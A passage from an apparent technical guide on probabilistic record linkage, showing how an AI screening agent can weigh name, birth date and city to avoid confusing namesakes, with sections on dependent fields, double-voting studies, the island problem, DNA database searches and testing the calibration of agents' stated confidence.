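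The same reasoning applies to any field in a record. Newcombe and colleagues gave little weight to matching birthplaces when both spouses were born in British Columbia, as most couples in the file were, but a great deal when one was born in Switzerland and the other in New Zealand.

Frequency weights change which pairs are accepted as matches. Winkler (2000), in *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, tested them at the US Census Bureau on two Los Angeles files of 20,000 records each. The number of accepted pairs rose from 12,455 to 13,136, mainly because of pairs that had rare names but disagreed on a few other details. Nobody knew which pairs were true matches, so we can't tell from the test how many of the additional matches were correct.

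The frequency has to come from the right population. Ortiz is a more common surname in Phoenix than in the United States as a whole, so a national figure would make a match there look stronger than it is. Typing errors cause a similar problem by making common names look rarer. If 10 of a file's 100 Smiths are misspelled, the file appears to contain only 90.

### Where m and u come from

The simplest way to estimate m and u is to count agreements in a sample of record pairs already known to be matches or non-matches. For birth date, m is the share of matches in which the dates agree, and u is the share of non-matches in which they agree. A random sample of pairs is usually good enough for estimating u, because almost all of the pairs belong to different people.

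Known matches are harder to get, but Fellegi and Sunter showed that they aren't strictly necessary. With three independent fields, a program can count how often each combination of fields agrees. This gives seven equations, enough to solve for three m's, three u's and the number of true matches.

With more fields, programs usually use a method called expectation-maximization. It starts with a rough guess at the prior and at every m and u, and uses these to calculate a match probability for each pair of records. It then recalculates each field's m as the rate of agreement over all the pairs, weighting each pair by its match probability. It recalculates u the same way, but weights each pair by the probability that it is not a match. The program then uses the new values to update the match probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values barely change. This works because true matches tend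 to agree on many fields at once. Two records that agree on name, address and sex probably belong to the same person, so pairs like this show how often birth dates agree in true matches.

The method can also sort pairs into two groups that aren't the matches and the non-matches, as Winkler warns in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* (2011). It needs sensible starting values and a set of pairs in which true matches are fairly common.

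The right values also vary from place to place. For the 1990 census, the Census Bureau estimated them separately for 457 regions, and field checks found a false match rate of 0.2%. In three regions, the number of pairs that needed human review jumped because two typists had bypassed the checks on year of birth, which made age useless for comparing the records they had typed.

An agent screening one applicant can't use expectation-maximization on that case alone, because the method needs many pairs. A screening company could estimate m and u from its past files and give the agent the results. Fellegi and Sunter allow weights to be reused if the new records come from the same population and the same record-keeping process. The second condition can fail without anyone noticing, as in the example of the typists.

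### Fields that agree together

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the fields are independent, which is often untrue of real data. The assumption holds only if a chance agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely when the records belong to different people, and an error in one field doesn't make an error in another more likely when they belong to the same person.

First names and surnames are the standard example. Resnick notes that two strangers who share a first name are more likely than average to share a surname, because names vary by ethnicity. Suppose one person in 80 is called Daniel and one in 1,000 is called Ortiz. Multiplying these frequencies gives one Daniel Ortiz in 80,000 people. But if Daniel is four times as common among people called Ortiz, the true figure is one in 20,000. An agent that multiplied the separate frequencies would report 60% for the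 first Ortiz record instead of 27%. Treating the full name as a single field, as the worked example does, avoids this error.

Newcombe and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the pairs of spouses' surnames in their marriage file occurred only once, but one pair of Indian names occurred in about 100 marriages. By custom, one of the names passed from father to son and the other from mother to daughter.

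The name and city in the Ortiz example may also be related. If 30% of people called Daniel Ortiz in the index live in Phoenix, compared with 10% of everyone else, the city multiplies the odds by less than 3 instead of by 8. This lowers the 27% to 11% but the 99.3% only to 97.8%, so ignoring the relationship changes the probability much less when the evidence is strong.

Relatives are a more serious problem. If the court record says only "D. Ortiz" and the applicant has a twin called Diego, the surname, initial and birth date fit both brothers, and so does the city if they both live there. The chance that a random stranger shares a birth date is 1 in 18,250, but for a twin it is close to 1. A father and son with the same name and address are a little easier to tell apart, because their birth dates differ. In Winkler's census data, the pairs that needed human review were mostly people from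 the same household whose records lacked both a first name and an age.

To correct for dependence, Resnick adds a multiplier for each pair of fields that tend to agree together. If the agent might be confusing the applicant with a relative, it can recalculate u for that relative instead of a random stranger.

Fellegi and Sunter thought that linking would usually still work when fields were dependent, if the records contained enough information, because the true matches would still score highest. When Winkler estimated error rates on files of people, assuming independence gave better results than the models he tried that included interactions between fields. But Fellegi and Sunter also warned that the weights can't be interpreted as probabilities when the independence assumption fails. This is often acceptable for someone merging two large files, who mainly needs the pairs ranked correctly,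 but an agent deciding whether 95% is enough needs the probability itself to be accurate.

### Copied, outdated and searched-for details

Web pages often copy one another. A local news site might report that a Daniel Ortiz of Phoenix, born in 1988, lost an eviction case, and four people-search sites might repeat it. All five pages give the same city, but the four copies add no evidence. An agent that counted the city five times would multiply the odds by 8 five times, and the 27% would become 99.9%. Before counting a second page, the agent should ask whether that page could have contradicted the first, which a copy could not. If the agent can't tell where a page got its information, it is safer to treat the page as a copy.

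Agreement and disagreement are both weaker evidence when a record is old. Suppose the court record is ten years old and only half of people still live in the same city after ten years. The m-probability for the city falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so agreement multiplies the odds by 5 instead of 8. Disagreement also lowers the odds less. If the name and full birth date agree but the city differs, the match probability is 90% instead of 79%. Names can change too, and Fellegi and Sunter's formulas include the chance that a person's name differs between two records that were both correct when written. An agent should therefore use different m-probabilities for old and new records, at least for addresses and surnames.

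An agent can easily count its search terms twice when it weighs matching details. If it searches for "Daniel Ortiz", every result will have that name. Winkler's 2000 paper describes the same problem in census work, where a program can't estimate a weight for a field that it used to select pairs of records, because all the pairs agree on that field.

The agent can start from the prior for the whole index, 1 in 20 million per record, and count the name, birth year and city once each. Or it can start from the list of results, where the name has already raised the odds on each record to about 1 in 1,050, and count only the birth year and city. Both methods correctly give 27%. If the agent starts from the list and counts the name again, it gets 99.99%. A language model can easily make this mistake, because the name appears in the results and looks like something it has just found.

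### When the evidence is free text

The method described so far needs records with separate fields, but much of what an agent reads is ordinary prose. A news article from June 2024 might mention "Daniel Ortiz, 36, a Phoenix roofer". A language model can work out that this man was born in 1987 or 1988, and that the applicant, born in March 1988, was 36 at the time. If the application doesn't give an occupation, "roofer" doesn't affect the probability of a match.

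Dasanaike tested how much modern language models help with matching. His program, EnsembleLink, combines them with measures of spelling to find the best match for each record. He compared it with fastLink and Splink, two programs based on the Fellegi–Sunter model. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of reported matches that are right) with recall (the share of true matches found). A perfect score is 100.

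| Task | EnsembleLink | fastLink | Splink |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina voters who had moved | 97.5 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| Names in six languages, matched to English | 75.9 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Summaries of bills, matched to the bills | 94.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For clean records with a name and birth year, language models added almost nothing over older programs. In a separate test with nicknames, the older programs scored about four to six points higher, but they failed when a first name and surname were in the wrong fields. They were also unsuited to the bills, because they had to compare whole paragraphs letter by letter.

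All these programs can pick the wrong person when the right one isn't in the records. When Dasanaike removed the true record for a fifth of the voters, EnsembleLink linked 6.5% of those voters to someone else, Splink 8.8% and fastLink 1.8%. With names in other languages, EnsembleLink made a false link in about a third of the cases where the true record was missing. The landlord's agent will often be looking for someone who isn't in the records.

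In the sanctions data, language models did much better than the older rule-based matcher. Smith and colleagues report an F1 of 99.0 for the best model, GPT-4o, and 91.3 for the rules. The gap is more significant than it looks because a program that called every pair a match would have scored 87. The rules accepted too many matches, while language models had more trouble with names written in different scripts. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, also found that language models often struggle with Indian names, which vary in structure and spelling. They trained a model first to break names into parts and then to match them, and report high precision.

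An agent could ask a language model for the match probability, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) warns that these models may be overconfident. It is probably safer to have the model extract the name, age, city and date from the text, leaving blank anything the text doesn't state, and have ordinary code do the multiplication. A person can then see which detail produced the result. This method still needs good values of m and u, and the model can still misread the text.

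A language model can also search for more evidence. Dasanaike had an agent with web access check 100 of EnsembleLink's matches, half of them from the quarter in which the program was least confident. The agent reached no judgment on about a third, mostly obscure names or names shared by several people or places. It was right on more than nine in ten of the rest.

However, collecting more material can make matching worse. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed language models a set of records belonging to one French company and asked whether a new record belonged to the same company. They varied only the number of correct records the model saw. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of records from other companies with similar names when it saw one correct record, and 24.5% when it saw 16. The rate of wrong acceptances also rose for six open-weight models,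 by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points.

The models found many more of the true matches with 16 records, but their ability to tell true matches from false ones improved only slightly. Mostly, their threshold for declaring a match fell. Repeating one record 16 times didn't have this effect, so prompt length wasn't the cause. A larger set gives a stranger's record more chances to resemble something in it, so u in the Fellegi–Sunter model rises as the set grows, and a matcher has to allow for that.

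One mistake also led to others. When Han and colleagues put one wrong record into a set of four, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B accepted further records from the wrong company 55% of the time, up from 31%. The records described companies, and results for people may differ. The number of records stopped mattering in a second dataset, where one record with a full address was usually enough to identify the company.

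A landlord's agent that builds a file on Ortiz could still run into the same problem. If it adds a namesake's court record, the next record about that namesake will fit the file better. The agent can avoid this by comparing each new record with the rental application, which Ortiz filled in himself, instead of with the whole file.

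## Allowing for strangers who share the same details

The landlord's agent can also reach the 27% for the Ortiz record by counting people, without odds or weights. About 50 of the million records in the court index belong to other men called Daniel Ortiz. On average, one of those 50 has the applicant's birth year, and one time in ten that record also gives Phoenix. So the search turns up 0.1 strangers' records on average. The chance that the applicant has a record in the index, and that it agrees on all three details, is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.8, or about 0.037. His share of the fitting records is therefore

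$$\frac{0.037}{0.037 + 0.1} \approx 27\%.$$

At an average of 0.1 strangers per applicant, a screening company that runs 100,000 such searches on people with similarly common names will turn up about 10,000 strangers' records and only about 3,700 that belong to the applicants. Requiring the full birth date would cut the strangers' records to about 27 and lose very few of the applicants' own.

The more records an index holds, the more strangers will match the same details. In the next table, the chance that Ortiz has a record stays at 5% and only the number of records searched changes.

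| Records in the index | Strangers who fit name, birth year and city | Match probability | Match probability with full birth date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 79% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 27% | 99.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 3.6% | 93% |
| 100,000,000 | 10 | 0.4% | 57% |

A larger index is also more likely to contain the applicant's own record, which partly offsets this. But the chance that he is in the index would have to rise from 5% to 50% to keep the probability at 27% as the index grows from one million records to ten million. That is hard to believe for a man who has always lived in Phoenix.

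### Shared names and shared birthdays

In a group of 23 people, two will more likely than not share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and any pair could match. Statisticians call this the birthday problem. Most people find it surprising because they think of the chance that somebody shares their own birthday, which is small.

Strangers can share both a name and a full birth date. Suppose a database holds 200 men called Daniel Ortiz, with birth dates spread evenly over 50 years. Each has about a 1% chance of sharing his full birth date with another. But the 200 men form 19,900 pairs, so the database probably contains about one pair with the same name and birth date. An agent looking up one applicant can mostly rely on a match on both details, but an agent that merges all records that match on both will sooner or later combine two different men.

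McDonald and Levitt applied this reasoning to elections in *Seeing Double Voting* (2008). *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) describes their paper as the most extensive earlier study of double voting. In New Jersey's records for the 2004 presidential election, McDonald and Levitt found 884 pairs of votes with the same first name, surname and birth date. They simulated how many such pairs would arise by chance and estimated that between 300 and 500 people had really voted twice, which would mean that around half of the pairs were coincidences.

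Even this number of double voters was probably far too high. The simulation drew each voter's birth year from the ages of all voters, but first names go in and out of fashion, so people who share a first name tend to be close in age. When Goel and colleagues ran the same method on national data, it gave about 200,000 double votes, roughly ten times their own estimate. Most of the difference came from fashions in names, and the rest from birthdays being spread unevenly within a year. More births fall on weekdays than on weekends, and women called June are often born in June.

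### Apparent double voters across the United States

Goel and colleagues started from a commercial file of 126 million votes in the 2012 presidential election. They set aside records with a birthday on the first of the month, because election officials sometimes enter that date when they don't know the real one. Such birthdays made up 14% of the file, when about 3% would be normal. They also dropped seven states where many pairs of voters shared a name, a birth date and an address. They suspected that many of these were fathers and sons whom the records wrongly showed with the same birth date. (An agent would find such a pair especially convincing, since the address matches too.)

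This left 104 million votes, and 763,133 pairs with the same first name, surname and birth date. To estimate how many pairs were real double votes, the researchers took each combination of first name, surname and birth year in turn. Let $n$ be the number of votes in such a group, $m$ the number of pairs in it that share a birthday, and $s$ the probability that two different people in it share one. The estimated number of double voters is

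$$\hat{k} = \frac{m - \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,s}{1-s}.$$

The numerator is the number of pairs found minus the number expected by chance. The denominator is a small correction, because a pair that is really one person can't also be a coincidence. For example, 100 voters with the same name and birth year form 4,950 pairs. If birthdays were spread evenly through the year, 13 or 14 of those pairs would share a birthday by chance, so finding 14 would be almost no evidence of double voting.

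Adding up all the groups gave 21,724 double votes, so about 97% of the pairs were two different people with the same full name and full birth date. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimate was one double vote for every 4,000 voters.

Some of those were probably clerical errors. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina politician, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration instead of her own. The registration was his, so comparing names and dates would not have caught the mistake. Goel and colleagues calculate that such errors in 1.3% of records would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. When they checked Philadelphia's poll books against its electronic file, they found votes wrongly credited to about 1% of unused registrations.

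### Crosscheck and the cost of acting on a match

The Interstate Crosscheck Program was a group of US states that pooled their voter registrations to find people registered in more than one state. It gave each state a list of its registrations that shared a first name, surname and birth date with one in another participating state. In 2012, it compared more than 45 million registrations and flagged more than a million.

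Goel and colleagues obtained Iowa's list, which showed whether the two registrations in a pair had the same last four Social Security digits. Two different people share these digits only one time in 10,000, so they are a good test of whether a pair is one person. The table covers the 34,900 pairs in 2012 that had both sets of digits.

| Who voted in 2012 | Same digits (one person) | Different digits (two people) |
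|---|---|---|
| Votes under both registrations | 7 | 1,476 |
| Vote under the earlier registration only | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Vote under the later or undated registration only | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| No vote | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |

About three quarters of the pairs were one person registered twice. But among pairs where both registrations were used to vote, only 7 in 1,483, or about 0.5%, were one person. The same details matched in both cases, but people often leave an old registration behind when they move, while almost nobody votes twice. An agent that reported every pair with two votes as fraud would therefore be wrong about 199 times in 200.

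The researchers also estimated what would happen if officials cancelled the older registration in each pair, as Indiana had told its local registrars to do. Counting only the pairs that were one person, this would have cancelled 2,542 registrations that people used to cast their only vote, while preventing 7 double votes. More than 300 legitimate votes would have been impeded for each double vote prevented. In these cases the match was correct but officials would have cancelled the wrong registration, because some people return to a state where they registered years ago, and states define the registration date differently.

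Officials often can't tell which pairs are one person, because about 65% of the pairs on Iowa's list lacked the digits for at least one registration. Among the pairs whose digits differed, a rule based on name and birth date alone could have impeded about 3,150 more votes. The list covers one state and isn't a random sample, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. Even if double voting were ten times as common, though, the rule would impede dozens of legitimate votes for each double vote it stopped.

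### The island problem

In the 1960s, a California jury convicted a couple who matched witnesses' descriptions of two criminals. The prosecution had estimated that only one couple in 12 million would match. A higher court overturned the verdict in 1968, largely because of the statistics. The case led theorists to study a simplified version called the island problem. *Forensic identification* (Slooten and Meester, 2012) sets it out as follows.

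An island has $N+1$ inhabitants, and one of them has committed a crime. The criminal has a certain trait, which each inhabitant has with probability $p$. An investigator tests one inhabitant at random and finds the trait. If everyone was equally suspect beforehand, the probability that this person is the criminal is

$$\frac{1}{1+Np}.$$

The criminal has the trait, and so do $Np$ other people on average. The investigator has found one of these $1+Np$ people and can't tell which. In the California case, if 6 million other couples could have committed the crime, the description alone would give a 67% probability that the couple was the right one, far below odds of 12 million to one.

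An agent faces this problem whenever it searches records that cover a small part of a population for someone who may not be in them. Suppose a bank's agent reads that police have charged a Daniel Ortiz with fraud in a city of 4 million people. The bank has 20,000 customers there, and exactly one is called Daniel Ortiz. If one person in 20,000 has that name, about 199 other people in the city have it too. Unless the bank's customers are especially likely to commit fraud, the chance that its customer is the accused man is 1 in 200. If the report gives a birth year and it matches, the chance rises to about 20%, and with a full birth date to about 99%. The first search finds only one Daniel Ortiz because the bank's customers are a small share of the city, but the agent may take the single result as proof that it has the right man.

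Uncertainty about $p$ lowers the probability further. Slooten and Meester show that if the estimate of $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, $p + \sigma^2/p$ should replace $p$ in the formula. If there are 10 million other inhabitants and one person in 100 million has the trait, the probability is 91% when $p$ is known exactly and 83% when the standard deviation is as large as the estimate. An agent with only a rough idea of how common a name is should therefore assume the name is more common than its best guess.

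The probability of having the right person also depends on how the investigator found them. If one other islander has the trait on average, a randomly chosen person who has it is the criminal with a probability of 50%. If the investigator searches the island until someone fits, the probability is about 63%. The first figure is lower because a match on a random person suggests that the trait is common, whereas a search of the whole island is bound to produce a match. Agents usually search rather than test people at random, but the higher figure holds only if the right person is among those they search.

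### The dispute over lone matches in large databases

Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether a match is weaker evidence when it comes from a search of a large database. They have mostly argued about DNA. Sometimes police test a man they already suspect. In other cases they have no suspect, so they run DNA from the crime scene through a database and find one profile that matches.

The US National Research Council took the cautious side in two reports. Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, describe both reports and reject their reasoning. The 1992 report recommended that police use a database match only as a reason to test more of the suspect's DNA, and that the jury hear only about the additional tests. The 1996 report would let the jury hear about the first match, but with the probability of a coincidence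 multiplied by the number of profiles in the database. It compared each profile to another throw of 20 coins, where all heads looks suspicious on the first throw but not if there have been a million throws.

Donnelly and Friedman reply that the court needs to know whether this particular man left the DNA, not whether the search was likely to match *somebody* by chance. A larger database makes a chance match with somebody more likely, but this man's own probability of matching by chance is the same however many other people are in it. The search also ruled out everyone else in the database, which makes the case against him slightly stronger. They compare it to looking for a biased coin in a piggy bank. If one coin lands heads 20 times in a row, finding that other coins are normal makes that coin more likely to be the biased one.

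They also point out that, under the Council's rule, a single match would count as evidence that the matching man is innocent if the profile occurs in one person in 10 million and the database holds 20 million people. The Council accepted that a single match would be conclusive if the database held everybody, but its rule makes the evidence weaker with every profile added.

Other statisticians supported the Council. *The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy* (2003) contrasts Balding and Donnelly, who found that a match is slightly stronger evidence after a database search, with Stockmarr, who concluded the opposite. Both sides used likelihood ratios, which measure how much a piece of evidence changes the odds.

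Donnelly and Friedman can disagree with Stockmarr about the likelihood ratio and still agree on the probability that the matching man is the source. Suppose a million people could have left the DNA, 100,000 of them are in the database, and one person in 10 million has the profile. Donnelly and Friedman start with odds of about 1 in a million that any one man is the source. A single match in the database multiplies those odds by about 11 million, to about 11 to 1. Stockmarr starts with the odds that the source is anyone in the database, which are 1 to 9. The match multiplies those odds by only 100, which also gives about 11 to 1, or a probability of about 92%.

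So an agent that calculates the match probability can use either method, as long as it doesn't mix them. If it mixed them by multiplying one man's odds of 1 in a million by 100, it would get 0.01% instead of 92%. The choice matters more in court, because an expert may tell the jury only the ratio. Donnelly and Friedman seem right about which ratio to give, since the person on trial is a particular man.

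The Council's worry does apply to how well a database performs over many searches. Slooten and Meester show that doubling the size of a database makes its lone matches more reliable only if doing so more than doubles the odds that it contains the right person. If the landlord's agent extends its search from Arizona to the whole country, it adds millions of people who are unlikely to be Ortiz, and a larger share of its lone matches may be wrong.

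### When the right person is not in the data

All of this assumes the agent can estimate the chance that the right person is in the records. Most tests of matching programs avoid the issue by always including that person, so a program can do very well on them and still be wrong most of the time in ordinary use.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, a study of finding the people behind pseudonymous accounts, give a formula for this. Let $\pi$ be the share of searches in which the right person is in the data. When he is, the program returns him at a rate $T$ and returns somebody else at a rate $F$. When he isn't, it returns somebody anyway at a rate $G$. Precision, the share of returned matches that are right, is then

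$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi F + (1-\pi)G}.$$

For example, a program might name the right person in 60% of the searches where he is present ($T = 0.6$), name the wrong person in 2% of those searches ($F = 0.02$), and name somebody in 1% of the searches where the right person is absent ($G = 0.01$).

| Share of searches with the right person in the data | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
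| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 6% |

The program behaves the same way in every row. In the 1% row, it finds the right person about 60 times in 10,000 searches and names the wrong person about 101 times. Nearly all of those errors come from searches where it should have returned nobody.

For the landlord's agent, the share is 5%. A developer would have to reduce $G$ from 1% to about 0.06% to raise the agent's precision from 74% to 95%. Improving how the program picks among records when the right one is present would hardly help, because $F$ causes few of the errors.

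In Dasanaike's test with missing voters, $G$ was 1.8% for fastLink and 6.5% for EnsembleLink, both far above 0.06%. If the programs kept these rates in a court search and made no other errors, their precision with 5% of applicants in the data would be about 75% for fastLink and 45% for EnsembleLink. A developer can measure $G$ by searching for people who are known to be absent from the data, and should do this before trusting any precision figure from a test in which everyone was present.

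### Names that many people in one group share

People in some ethnic groups share names more often than people in others, so a single matching rule will falsely match them more often. A rule that matches couples by surname would work well for most couples in Newcombe and colleagues' marriage file, but badly for the hundred or so who shared the same pair of Indian names.

Naming customs can also make birth dates less useful for telling people apart. Goel and colleagues found that voters called Josefina were unusually likely to have been born on March 19, the day associated with that name. Two Josefinas born in the same year are therefore more likely to share a birth date than two Michaels. Communities that often name children after the saint of the day will have more of these matches than a national average suggests.

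Differences in how common names are can have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose a typical name in one group belongs to one person in 100,000, and in another group to one in 5,000. With the million-record index and a rule that requires the name, birth year and city to agree, searches for 10,000 applicants from each group would return about 200 strangers' records for the first group and about 4,000 for the second. A match would be right 65% of the time for the first group and less than 9% for the second, so reporting only overall accuracy would hide most of the problem.

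Slooten and Meester work out how to weigh a match when a trait is more common in some groups than in others. Once the investigator knows that the criminal has the trait, the strength of a suspect's match depends on how common the trait is in the suspect's own group. But the criminal is also more likely to come from a group where the trait is common, and the prior has to include that shift. An agent can avoid guessing anyone's ethnicity by using how often the actual name appears in the records it searches, although this won't correct for birthdays that cluster around a name day.

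Using the right frequency removes only part of the difference between the groups. If the agent requires a match probability of 95%, records from both groups pass once the full birth date agrees, but the second group still gets about 11 strangers' records per 10,000 applicants, compared with about 0.5 per 10,000 for the first. Where the court left out the full birth date, the agent must find another detail or leave the record unmatched. This protects a tenant from a namesake's eviction, but when a match would help the person, such as by finding an unclaimed refund, people with common names will miss the benefit more often.

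## Testing whether an agent's stated confidence is right

A landlord could tell the screening agent to report a court record only if it is at least 95% sure that the record is the applicant's. This rule protects Ortiz only if about 97 in 100 of the records that the agent rates as 97% certain belong to the applicant. Agents and matching programs often produce numbers that look like probabilities but mean something else.

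### Scores, stated confidence and match probability

A similarity score measures how alike two records look. OpenSanctions publishes a large database of sanctioned people and politicians. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes two Austrian records that scored 0.97 out of 1, although one was for a deputy councillor in Schlins and the other for a deputy councillor in Schruns, a different village. Hand and Christen's *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms* points out that the same value can mean different things in different methods, so scores from two programs aren't comparable.

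Stated confidence is the number a language model gives when asked how sure it is, and it depends on the question. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built an agent that searches the web for bad news about bank customers. The agent asks a model how confident it is that a document "describes a person named [NAME]". If the customer is named Daniel Ortiz, an article about a different Daniel Ortiz should still get the highest confidence, because it does describe a person with that name.

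A match probability is an estimate of how often similar matches are right, so a developer can check it by counting how many of them were. The developer can convert the other two numbers into match probabilities only by comparing them with cases where the correct answer is known.

### Measuring calibration on 1,000 matches

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, a developer groups the agent's matches by stated confidence and calculates what fraction of each group is right. The results below are invented.

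| Stated confidence | Matches | Right | Share right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 480 | 96% | 3 |
| 95% | 250 | 225 | 90% | 5 |
| 80% | 150 | 105 | 70% | 10 |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 86% | |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each by its number of matches:

$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 5 + 0.15 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 10 = 5.25 \text{ points}.$$

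The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 10 points.

Both measures can mislead someone who sets a high threshold. The top row has the smallest gap, but an agent that is right 99% of the time would make 5 errors in 500 matches, and this agent made 20. For consequential actions, comparing expected and actual errors is better than looking at the gap in points.

An agent can also be perfectly calibrated and useless. If it gave 86% for every match in the table, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell the good matches from the bad. So a test should also measure discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct match has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. (Good discrimination is enough for deciding which matches to check first, which is how re-identification researchers often use confidence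 scores.)

### How well confidence tracks correctness

Dasanaike measured both properties for the matches that several programs proposed. One program, fuzzylink, learns from pairs of records labeled by GPT-5.2. EnsembleLink's confidence is based partly on how far the best candidate scores above the second best. This confidence ranks matches but isn't a probability, so its calibration error can't be calculated until someone converts it to one.

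| Program and task | Discrimination | Calibration error (points) | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastLink, voters | 0.95 | 2 | 0 |
| Splink, voters | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| fuzzylink, voters | 0.96 | 7 | 1 |
| EnsembleLink, voters | 0.97 | – | 0 |
| fuzzylink, names in six languages | 0.76 | 25 | 1 |
| EnsembleLink, names in six languages | 0.87 | – | 1 |

On clean voter records, fastLink and Splink gave fairly accurate probabilities without any correction. Across languages, fuzzylink gave probabilities far below its actual accuracy. These voters all had a record to find, so the results are weak evidence about searches for people who may not be in the data.

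*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* tested RoBERTa, a small language model, on pairs of products, songs, citations and companies. The average calibration error, which is the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, was only 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points, mostly because the model gave nearly every pair a score close to 0 or 1 and was usually right. In its worst confidence bands, which held few pairs, the gap was between 31 and 93 points. A model with a low average error can therefore still give very poor estimates for doubtful cases.

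Agents seem to overestimate their chances of completing a whole task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its success on computer tasks, by 13 to 41 percentage points. On harder tasks, the models' success rates fell more than their estimates did. Neither study tested identity matching, but both are reasons to distrust an agent that says it is 95% sure it has the right person.

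### Tests on sanctions lists and bad news

Banks must check customers and payments against sanctions lists, and most of their software's alerts are false. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff study, compared language models with traditional "fuzzy" matching of spellings. The study used 260 organization names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists, each with four variants: an exact copy, a true match written differently, a near miss and something unrelated. The researchers used GPT-4o to help write the close variants and tested other models on them.

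At thresholds from 80 to 95 out of 100, the larger models made 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true ones. Smaller models made 80% fewer false matches. The models' scores bunched near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold hardly changed the results. A threshold is therefore easy to choose, but a stricter one would remove few of the remaining errors.

The study provides little evidence about namesakes because it left out personal names and its near misses were all spelled differently from the originals. Allen and Hatfield also propose saving time by accepting identical strings automatically and sending only uncertain pairs to a language model. If a bank did this with personal names alone, it would accept every namesake as a match.

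Smith and colleagues tested matching on records of people, companies and other entities. Their precision and recall figures imply that a rule-based matcher wrongly accepted about 61% of the pairs that weren't matches and missed 0.6% of those that were. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a language model small enough to run locally, wrongly accepted about 5% and missed about 2%. The non-matches were hard to rule out because an earlier filter had removed pairs with nothing in common.

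Chernakov and colleagues tested their bad-news agent on four groups. The scores run from 0 to 1, and each range covers three language models.

| Group | Mean risk score |
|---|---|
| Prolific computer scientists | 0.015–0.029 |
| Politicians and other public officials | 0.063–0.087 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.167–0.179 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.730–0.863 |

The groups' average scores are in the expected order, but they don't show how often the agent blamed someone for a namesake's crime. The computer scientists are also an easy test, since a search for a prolific researcher probably returns pages about that researcher, while a search for an ordinary tenant may return only pages about other people. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may confuse people who share a name, and that turning its scores into calibrated probabilities is still an open problem.

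### Why overall accuracy misleads

If 5% of applicants have a court record, an agent that never reports one is right about 95% of applicants. Accuracy overstates performance even more when it is measured over pairs of records. Hand and Christen note that a program can easily reach 99.99% accuracy on large databases by calling every pair a non-match.

Precision also depends on the share of true matches in the test. In Smith and colleagues' data, 77% of the pairs were true matches, and the DeepSeek model's precision was 98.6%. If only 1% of the pairs were true matches and the pairs were just as hard to judge, its precision would be about 18%.

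Hand and Christen show that the F1 score is a weighted average of precision and recall whose weights depend on how many matches the program reports. If there are 100 true matches, F1 gives recall twice the weight of precision for a program that reports 50 matches, and half the weight for one that reports 200. The weight given to false matches relative to missed ones should depend on the harm each does, so a developer should report the two error rates separately rather than rely on F1.

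### Building a test set

Most of the non-matches in a test should be namesakes, preferably with a similar age or city, because almost any program can tell apart people with different names. The agent should also be tested on an index as large as the real one. Dasanaike's EnsembleLink ranked the right voter first 99.9% of the time among 10,000 records but 97.6% among a million.

The test should also include people who are absent from the data, in about the proportion expected in real use. It should cover names from every script and naming custom the agent will handle, because results from one kind of name may not carry over to another. In Dasanaike's tests, fastLink falsely linked only 1.8% of the absent voters, but 88% of the absent names when matching across languages.

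Testing an agent's stated confidence requires knowing which matches are correct, and that knowledge must come from a source the agent can't see. Resnick and Asher describe several such sources in *Measurement of Type I and Type II Record Linkage Error*. One is a unique identifier, such as a patient's National Health Service number in England, which testers hold back and then use to check the matches. This tends to understate errors, because records that lack the identifier often have other flaws too. Another is the people concerned. Researchers in Tanzania settled links while talking to the person whose records they were linking, and then found that 39% of the links an automated program made at its lowest threshold were wrong.

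Human labels can be biased as well. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026), a study of Chinese authors' names, had annotators label a pair as a match only when the evidence was clear. This rule is sensible for merging records, but in a test it can make a correct match look like an error. It is better to label doubtful pairs as unresolved and report them separately.

Testers should break error rates down by group, partly because some groups share names more often. In one study that Resnick and Asher review, possible false matches in English hospital records were more common among premature babies and babies of Asian ethnicity.

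### How many cases a test needs

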